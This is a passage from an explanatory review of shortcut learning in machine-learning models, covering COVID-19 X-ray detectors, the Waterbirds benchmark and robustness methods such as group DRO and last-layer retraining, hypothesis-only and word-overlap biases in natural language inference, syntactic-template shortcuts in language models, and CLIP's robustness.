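The Henry Ford, Valencia and MIDRC collections show that data collection improved after the first months of the pandemic, and the model trained on Henry Ford data still performed well at other hospitals. In related fields, programs still tend to score higher when the test data comes from the same source as the training data. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 review, found that programs detected 94% of fractures in studies with held-out tests and 85% in studies with external tests, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The studies tested different programs, so the shift in data may not explain the whole gap.

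Researchers still use mixed collections from the pandemic. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a training method meant to prevent shortcuts in chest X-ray models. It penalises a network when its explanation map marks the background more than the lungs, or when the network depends too heavily on shape, texture or brightness alone. The method raised the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.899 to 0.931. However, they trained and tested on halves of the same public collection, which includes X-rays from several hospitals and countries, so a network that recognised the sources could have done well in both halves.

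The way the researchers prepared the data may have added another shortcut. The collection had 3,616 X-rays of COVID-19 and 1,345 of viral pneumonia, and they wanted 5,000 in each class. They filled the gap with flipped, rotated, brightened and blurred copies, and removed surplus pictures from the two larger classes, normal lungs and lung opacity. About 73% of the viral pneumonia pictures and 28% of the COVID-19 pictures were altered copies, while none in the other two classes were. Because the researchers made the copies before dividing the data, versions of one X-ray could end up in both the training and test sets. Directing the network's attention to the lungs would not stop it from using the alterations as a shortcut, because they affect the lungs too.

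## Birds on the wrong background: what retraining methods must know about the data

The COVID-19 detectors did better on outside data once researchers took positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals. Designers can't always collect new data, so other researchers have tried to train a sound model on data that favours a shortcut. They often compare their methods on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019).

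The Waterbirds dataset contains images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Each combination of bird type and background is a group.

| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

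A program that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures (95%) correctly. It would get all 240 pictures in the two small groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) would be zero.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough mismatched pictures to measure performance on every group. Researchers weight the groups by their share of the training set when they report an average, so the average is roughly what an ordinary held-out test would give.

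Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the training pictures in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had probably memorised many of these, since Lim and colleagues found that networks learn the background first on this data.

### Training for the worst group

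Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that average. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i).

Here θ is the network's weights, n_g is the number of pictures in group g, and ℓ is the loss on each picture, summed over the group. The expected loss on any mixture of the groups can't exceed the worst group's expected loss, so the designer doesn't need to know how often birds will appear on the wrong background once the network is in use.

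The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η·loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with a high loss therefore gain influence during training.

At first, group DRO helped less than Sagawa and colleagues had hoped. A network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, which leaves almost nothing to improve in the worst one. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training picture. With this penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, while ordinary training fell to 21.3% because it gave up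 accuracy on the small groups.

Small groups are also easier to overfit. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Their best model had an average accuracy of 93.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. However, the method requires someone to suspect that the background is a shortcut and label it in every training picture.

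### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) present in *Just Train Twice*, avoids labelling the training pictures by group. It first trains an ordinary network for a limited time and collects the training pictures that this network gets wrong, called the error set E. It then trains a second network to minimise

λ · (total loss on E) + (total loss on all other pictures).

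If λ is 50, each picture in the error set counts 50 times. The researchers expected a briefly trained network to rely on the background and fail where the background was misleading. It largely did, as the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. The second network had an average accuracy of 93.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%.

More than half of the error set was waterbirds on water, where the background matched the bird. The first network probably missed them because only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. Without these pictures in the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The method therefore corrects for the shortage of waterbirds as well as for the misleading backgrounds.

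The method still needs group labels for choosing settings such as λ and the length of the first training run. Liu and colleagues normally chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the test set fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% from ordinary training. A small number of labels, about 119 validation pictures, was still enough to reach 86.9%, while half as many gave 76.0%.

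### Refitting the last layer

A neural network can be divided into a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which computes a weighted sum of them for each answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network as usual, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from every group. For Waterbirds, they took this set from the validation data, repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. This gave an average accuracy of 94.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, and only the validation pictures needed group labels.

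The rest of the network did not change, so it must already have been extracting useful information about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by testing ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on data with 95% matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test and 93.7% on the grey pictures. For a network trained only on matching backgrounds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey pictures reached 95.5%, which is hardly better.

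These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned suitable features before seeing any Waterbirds pictures. To address this, the researchers also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder image's class almost as well as a network trained on the harder images alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the harder images showed clothes or other digits, but not if they showed cars and trucks.

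Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, so retraining that layer cannot use them. They instead select features from all layers, and report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Last-layer retraining also had a limited effect when Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape instead of texture. Refitting the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

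### Throwing away most of the pictures

A much simpler method does nearly as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group to the size of the smallest and trained in the ordinary way. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO in their own runs, a difference within the margin of error.

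The table sets this beside the results above. The figures come from different teams, and Kirichenko and colleagues trained the ordinary network.

| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background alone | 95.0% | 0% | None |
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% | None |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | Validation set |
| Group balancing | Not reported | 89.1% | Training and validation sets |
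| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | Training and validation sets |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | Validation set |

Balancing does not always work this well. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group and balancing only 68.9%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the shortcut there helps with only a small proportion of the examples, and that balancing therefore loses more accuracy by discarding data than it gains by removing the shortcut.

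Their results also show that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on tuning. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Tuned this way, ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and Just Train Twice reached 85.6%, so the large advantage Liu and colleagues had found disappeared. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

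The repairs lower average accuracy by about four or five points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. Based on the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report, an ordinary network would be right about 86% of the time if half the birds appeared on the wrong background, whereas group DRO is right at least 91.4% of the time in every group. The ordinary network would be the better choice if more than roughly 80% of the birds appeared on matching backgrounds. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a spurious feature can provide useful context and that removing it may not always be best.

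### Two datasets that look identical

Just Train Twice assumes that the feature a network learns first is the wrong one. A method that uses no group labels, even for tuning, would have to rely entirely on an assumption like this. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can identify the wrong feature from the data alone.

In their setting, the examples come from several environments, such as different places or years, but the designer has only the inputs and labels, not the environment each example came from. The core features directly cause the label, so their relation to it is the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label may vary. According to the theorem, for any such dataset, another process with different core features could have produced exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels.

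The example uses two features, which can be pictured as the shape and colour of a digit. The features and the label each have two possible values. Half of the data comes from environment A and half from environment B. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in two possible processes.

| | Shape agrees, A | Shape agrees, B | Colour agrees, A | Colour agrees, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
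| Shape is the core feature | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour is the core feature | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Once the environments are merged, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both processes. Their errors are independent, so both features are right in 63.75% of the examples, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. These figures are the same whichever feature is the core one, so more examples would make the estimates more precise but would not show which feature is core. A designer who knew the environments could see which feature agrees with the label at the same rate in all of them.

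Lin and colleagues tested this with two sets of coloured digits, one for each process. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. One method, which infers the environments from a first model's behaviour, scored 67.2% when shape was the core feature and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training relied on colour and scored 14.5% and 80.1% in the same two cases. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that is optimal in every environment, scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively, but the researchers had labelled each example with its environment.

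Methods without such information can still succeed despite the theorem. Treating the easier feature as spurious is a good guess for Waterbirds, but a method can't confirm that guess from the pictures and labels.

Lin and colleagues show that designers can do without labels for the shortcut itself if they have other records, such as the time or place of a photograph, that meet two conditions. First, the record must not help predict the label once the core features are known. Second, for each spurious feature, it must be possible to split the data by the record into groups where the feature's link with the label differs. A hospital's name could fail the first condition, because when an X-ray leaves some doubt, knowing that the hospital has a high rate of pneumonia raises the odds that the patient has it.

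In one experiment, models learned to recognise smiles in face data where smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training was 47.6% accurate in the worst test setting. The researchers' method reached 67.3% without being given anyone's gender, using seven other annotations such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With only one annotation, it did no better than ordinary training. Another experiment trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. Coordinates raised accuracy from 58.3% to 66.1%, but climate records raised it only to 62.5%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the first condition, because climate itself helps to predict land cover.

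### A convenient validation set

Waterbirds makes tuning easier than it would be in practice, because its validation set, like its test set, shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a designer would normally set aside a random part of the skewed training data for validation. A validation set of the same size drawn that way would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single picture would change the accuracy on that group by seven points.

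Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several repairs under these harder conditions, with little data and a validation set as skewed as the training set. They found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable. The shortage also limits last-layer retraining, because the smallest group determines the size of the balanced set. Delzer and Bender ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which sorts explanation maps. SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups.

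Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in their tests. It alters a picture just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the background changed, for example, the expert says no, and the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. The method needs no group labels and can work even if the small groups are empty, because it relies on the expert's knowledge of the task instead. In large experiments, researchers can replace the expert with an unbiased model, but a designer with a biased dataset would not usually have one. Bender also helped to develop the method, so a test by another team would be valuable.

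### Several shortcuts, or an unknown one

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, which is known to the benchmark's users. *The Clever Hans Mirage* argues that good results on such benchmarks guarantee robustness against only a few spurious correlations, and that a model may rely on others when a method suppresses the targeted one. *ExMap* (2024) reports this effect on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for one shortcut reduced the network's reliance on that shortcut but increased its reliance on the other.

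*Spawrious* (2023) criticises the usual benchmarks for pairing one spurious feature with one label. It provides 152,064 generated images. In some of its image sets, a group of animals appears with a group of backgrounds in training, and the pairing is reversed in the test.

Other evidence supports the methods. After discarding some benchmarks as invalid, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that reweighting, resampling and group DRO still have consistently high worst-group accuracy. Designers may not have to name the shortcut exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, in which hair colour is correlated with gender, but gave group DRO labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. But lipstick is closely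 related to gender, so the researchers still had a good idea of what to look for.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested a correction that requires no such idea. They asked Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one gender word in the input changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to all the diagnoses.

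The method checks which answer the model favours at each layer. If that preference grows stronger in later layers, the method reinforces it. If a preference for "yes" doesn't grow enough, the method counteracts it. If the favoured answer differs between early and late layers, the method leaves the model's answer unchanged. This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the disease most affected by the gender word, the share of answers that changed when that word changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%.

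## Language models that answer from the form of a sentence

A single word can mislead a language model, as the gender words in the discharge summaries did. A model could also guess many answers from single words in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which researchers use to test whether a program understands text. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must label the hypothesis as entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, or neutral if it could be true or false given the premise.

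The premises are photo captions. For each one, a crowd worker, paid online for small tasks, wrote one hypothesis per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%. Whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise. Since the classifier never received the premises, the extra accuracy came from how people had written the hypotheses.

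Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "never". They also contained "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", because many captions were about dogs. Entailments contained general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses added details and had a median length of nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns, since their sample entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors."

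Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that used both sentences. The best was right on 86.5% of all examples, 93.4% of those that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% of the others. The others may also be harder for reasons unrelated to telltale words, so the gap is only a rough measure of the shortcut's effect. Deleting the easy examples would not fix the dataset. If a designer removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign that the hypothesis is not a contradiction.

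Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, fine-tuned on SNLI hypotheses without their premises, scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples that GPT-4 had written.

### Word overlap

Another shortcut uses both sentences. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it. To find out whether models had learned the rule, they built HANS, a test made from sentence templates. Half of its 30,000 pairs break the rule. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."

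HANS also covers two narrower rules. In some pairs, the hypothesis copies consecutive words, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced." In others, it copies a whole clause, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. The models nearly always answered "entailment", so they did very well on the pairs that fit the rules. On the pairs that break them, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but failed on every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object. Earlier work suggested that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, which did not make clear that the difference mattered.

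Adding 30,000 training examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, raised most of the models' scores on HANS to a high level. The improvement did not always extend to kinds of sentence missing from those examples. When the added examples included passive premises that don't entail their hypotheses but none that do, BERT got all of the ones that do wrong, probably because it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

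Held-out scores did not reveal these failures. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes versions of BERT that scored similarly on MultiNLI but whose accuracy on the overlap pairs that break the rule ranged from 5% to 55%. Like the fifty copies of ResNet-50, they performed similarly only on the kind of data they had trained on.

Larger models and longer training helped a great deal. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text.

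| Model | Passes through the training data | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on overlap pairs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 92.4% |

BERT-base's gain came partly from answering "entailment" less often, so its accuracy on the pairs that fit the rule fell from 97.3% to 62.0%. RoBERTa-large improved without this loss, but it still got only 23.9% of the misleading pairs right on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing.

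The improvement also depended on a few training examples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) counts 727 examples in MultiNLI that break the overlap rule, fewer than 0.2% of the training set. When trained without them, most pretrained models fell to near-random accuracy on HANS. Pretraining apparently helped the models learn from rare counterexamples but could not replace them. A designer who discarded those 727 examples as oddities would have seen no change in the held-out score.

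By 2023, the plain overlap rule was no longer a problem for the best models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best accuracy was 98.9% on the overlap part of HANS, but only about 70% on copied runs of words and 71% on copied clauses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, showed a similar pattern without fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that it correctly answered 100% of the overlap pairs that break the rule, but 73.5% of those with copied runs and 80.0% of those with copied clauses.

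When Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, even though the right answers hadn't changed. Negation may not explain the whole drop, because repeating a phrase such as "and red is red" five times also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%.

Models trained on SNLI could rely too heavily on "not", but other language models give it too little weight. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The models did register the negation, which made them favour the wrong answer less strongly. Switching off some of their attention modules, the parts that pass information between words, largely corrected their preference. The study traces this bias to pretraining. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on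 Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation.

### Whether every telltale word is a shortcut

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. This applies even to words that seem to be good evidence for a label, unlike "cat" for a contradiction. A film review containing "amazing" is probably positive, but the word can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. A competent reader works out the meaning from the whole sentence. Gardner and colleagues therefore want test data in which no single word helps predict the label. With two labels, each word would appear equally often with both.

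They also show why people rarely produce such data. Suppose that "amazing" starts out equally common in positive and negative examples, but that whoever collects the data rejects a negative example containing it with probability r. For every positive example kept, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive examples among those with the word is

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 50%, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues' strict statistical test would detect a share of 52.6% after about 9,000 occurrences of the word. In SNLI, their test flagged many more words than earlier analyses had, including common ones such as "for", "to" and "there". A model fine-tuned on SNLI had learned these associations. When the input was a single word, the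 model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly flagged words than for weakly flagged ones.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats different correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive reviews, the first because these reviewers like pizza. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" to mean "bad". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new reviews. In Eisenstein's simple model of reviews, every word is uninformative only if exactly half the sentences in both positive and negative reviews contain a negation. Real text almost never meets this condition, so a designer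 needs to know the subject to decide which correlations are dangerous.

Negation tells a model more about the label than "pizza" does, but less than "amazing". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that labels often depend on features like negation, even though the feature alone does not determine the label. Training a model to ignore "not" would therefore be a mistake.

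Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing is a workable goal. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs of words and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these examples. They add that some correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so.

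The two sides have partly different aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps sort real reviews accurately, but they object to counting that accuracy as evidence that a machine understands language. A designer who only wants to sort reviews can follow Eisenstein and concentrate on words like "pizza".

### Questions with a familiar grammar

A model can also use the grammar of a sentence as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with this template are about geography, a model could learn to give a geographical answer whenever the template appears, whatever the words mean.

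To test for this, Shaib and colleagues use five versions of a prompt:

- The exact version keeps the wording from training.
- The synonym version replaces words with similar ones, as in "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- The antonym version keeps the grammar but spoils the meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?"
- The disfluent version fills the template with random words, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
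- The paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the grammar, as in "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

In their example, the model answers even "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France".

For a controlled experiment, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague so that only the grammar would indicate the subject area. In one version of the country template, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models already pretrained on about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and tested it with two kinds of prompts. In-domain prompts paired each type of fact with its template from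 training. Cross-domain prompts used a template from another subject area, such as the genre template filled in with a place and its country.

The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2, which were also trained to follow requests. Each cell shows in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
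| Exact | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonym | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Antonym | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Disfluent | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

When a template was used in its own subject area, the models gave the trained answer about as often to prompts that meant the opposite as to prompts that meant the same. When the template came from another area, accuracy on the exact prompts fell by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Nonsense prompts produced the trained answer at most 27% of the time, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an extreme case.

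The vague wording makes the drop harder to interpret. A person could not tell from "has a fundamental association with" whether the answer should be a country, a founder or a genre. In this training set, often only the grammar indicated which, so a model that relied on grammar was using the best clue available. The experiment shows that a model will learn to answer from grammar when grammar helps predict the answers in its training data, but it does not show how often this is the case in ordinary training data.

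Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models on tasks from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning dataset that presents each task in a fixed set of templates. When they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and from 69% to 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). Meta's Llama-4-Maverick (2025) scored 33% both in-domain and cross-domain. On a version of SNLI, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 44% to 21%, and Llama's only from 84% to 81%. But when the prompts contained antonyms, Llama's accuracy on the tweets fell from 67% to 22%.

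Part of these drops comes from the method. The researchers did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it and cross-domain if not. A model that fails with one wording will probably also fail with a synonymous one, whatever the reason. The results may also rest on very few prompts, since all four of Llama's in-domain scores on the tweets are multiples of one sixth.

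Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative, because they could confirm training on FlanV2 only for OLMo-2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They also found that phrasing borrowed from other tasks could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In MIT's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, the study's senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, calls the weakness a by-product of how models are trained and says users are unlikely to expect it.

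### Letting a language model propose the shortcuts

In all these studies, a person had to think of the shortcut before testing for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model for this step. The language model reads training examples without their labels, suggests patterns, such as the hypothesis containing "never", and writes a line of code to check for each one. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern predicts falls, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

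From 5,000 MultiNLI examples, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when it was present. A data audit alone would have ranked that pattern near the top.

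UNMASK tested 13 patterns of sentiment words in film reviews and found that BERT depended on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the label records. The result also fits Eisenstein's view of "amazing". But the test may miss some dependence on these words, because an edit that must keep a review positive will often replace one positive word with another, which the classifier could use just as well.

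The patterns can also serve as the group labels that many retraining methods need. On a dataset of toxic online comments, refitting BERT's last layer with these labels raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-made labels. On HANS, the best of several repairs raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, but only to 65.0%. UNMASK can only find shortcuts that someone could write as a simple rule about the text, so it misses others, such as a general difference in style. Because the edits often remove several patterns together, the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit.

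### Long articles and fake news

The length of a text can differ between classes because of where people collected the examples. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, examined a collection of 10,083 news articles in Urdu. The fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, because real news often came as brief agency reports. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, was trained on this collection and was 92.9% accurate on held-out articles. On another Urdu collection, in which both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 words, it labeled 99.7% of the articles fake. Half were fake, so its accuracy was 50.1%. A model trained on the second collection was 77.3% accurate on the first.

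Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake. This would explain why it gave almost everything the same label, but the evidence is incomplete. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained the model, its held-out accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the model could do nearly as well with much less information about length.

The sources may have mattered more than length, as they did with the COVID-19 X-rays. In ISOT, an English collection, real and fake articles had similar lengths, but all the real ones came from the news agency Reuters. A model trained on it was 100% accurate on held-out articles and 50.1% accurate on another English collection. The real and fake Urdu articles also came from different sources, with real news from newspaper and broadcaster websites and fake news from fact-checking sites and social media.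 Cutting the articles in the second Urdu collection to 50 words and testing the model trained on 50-word articles on them would help to separate the effects of length and source, but Haroon does not report such a test.

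## Models trained on web data that nobody has read

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model it released in 2021, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. That is too many for anyone to look through, whereas one person could read Haroon's 10,083 Urdu news articles in about two weeks. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier image models when the style of the pictures changed, even though the horse photographs and the COVID-19 X-rays suggest that such a collection would be full of shortcuts. This result is some of the best evidence that designers can rely on a model without understanding its data.

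### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. In training, the model receives a picture and 32,768 texts, and has to pick the one that appeared with the picture on the web. After training, a user can turn CLIP into a classifier by naming the categories. To sort cats from dogs, the user supplies the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that matches the picture better. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model has not trained on any examples from the task.

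OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, compares it with ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Both are 76.2% accurate on ImageNet's own test. On ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the ResNet falls to 64.3% and CLIP only to 70.1%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the ResNet scores 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%. (CLIP can do better there than on ImageNet itself because the test covers only 200 of the 1,000 categories.)

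OpenAI's explanation is that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who studies only the questions from past exams. CLIP had not trained on the benchmark, so it could not learn the benchmark's peculiarities. To test this, the company fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven datasets that measure robustness did not rise. This is what one would expect if the classifier had learned shortcuts that work mainly on ImageNet.

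### Accuracy on the line

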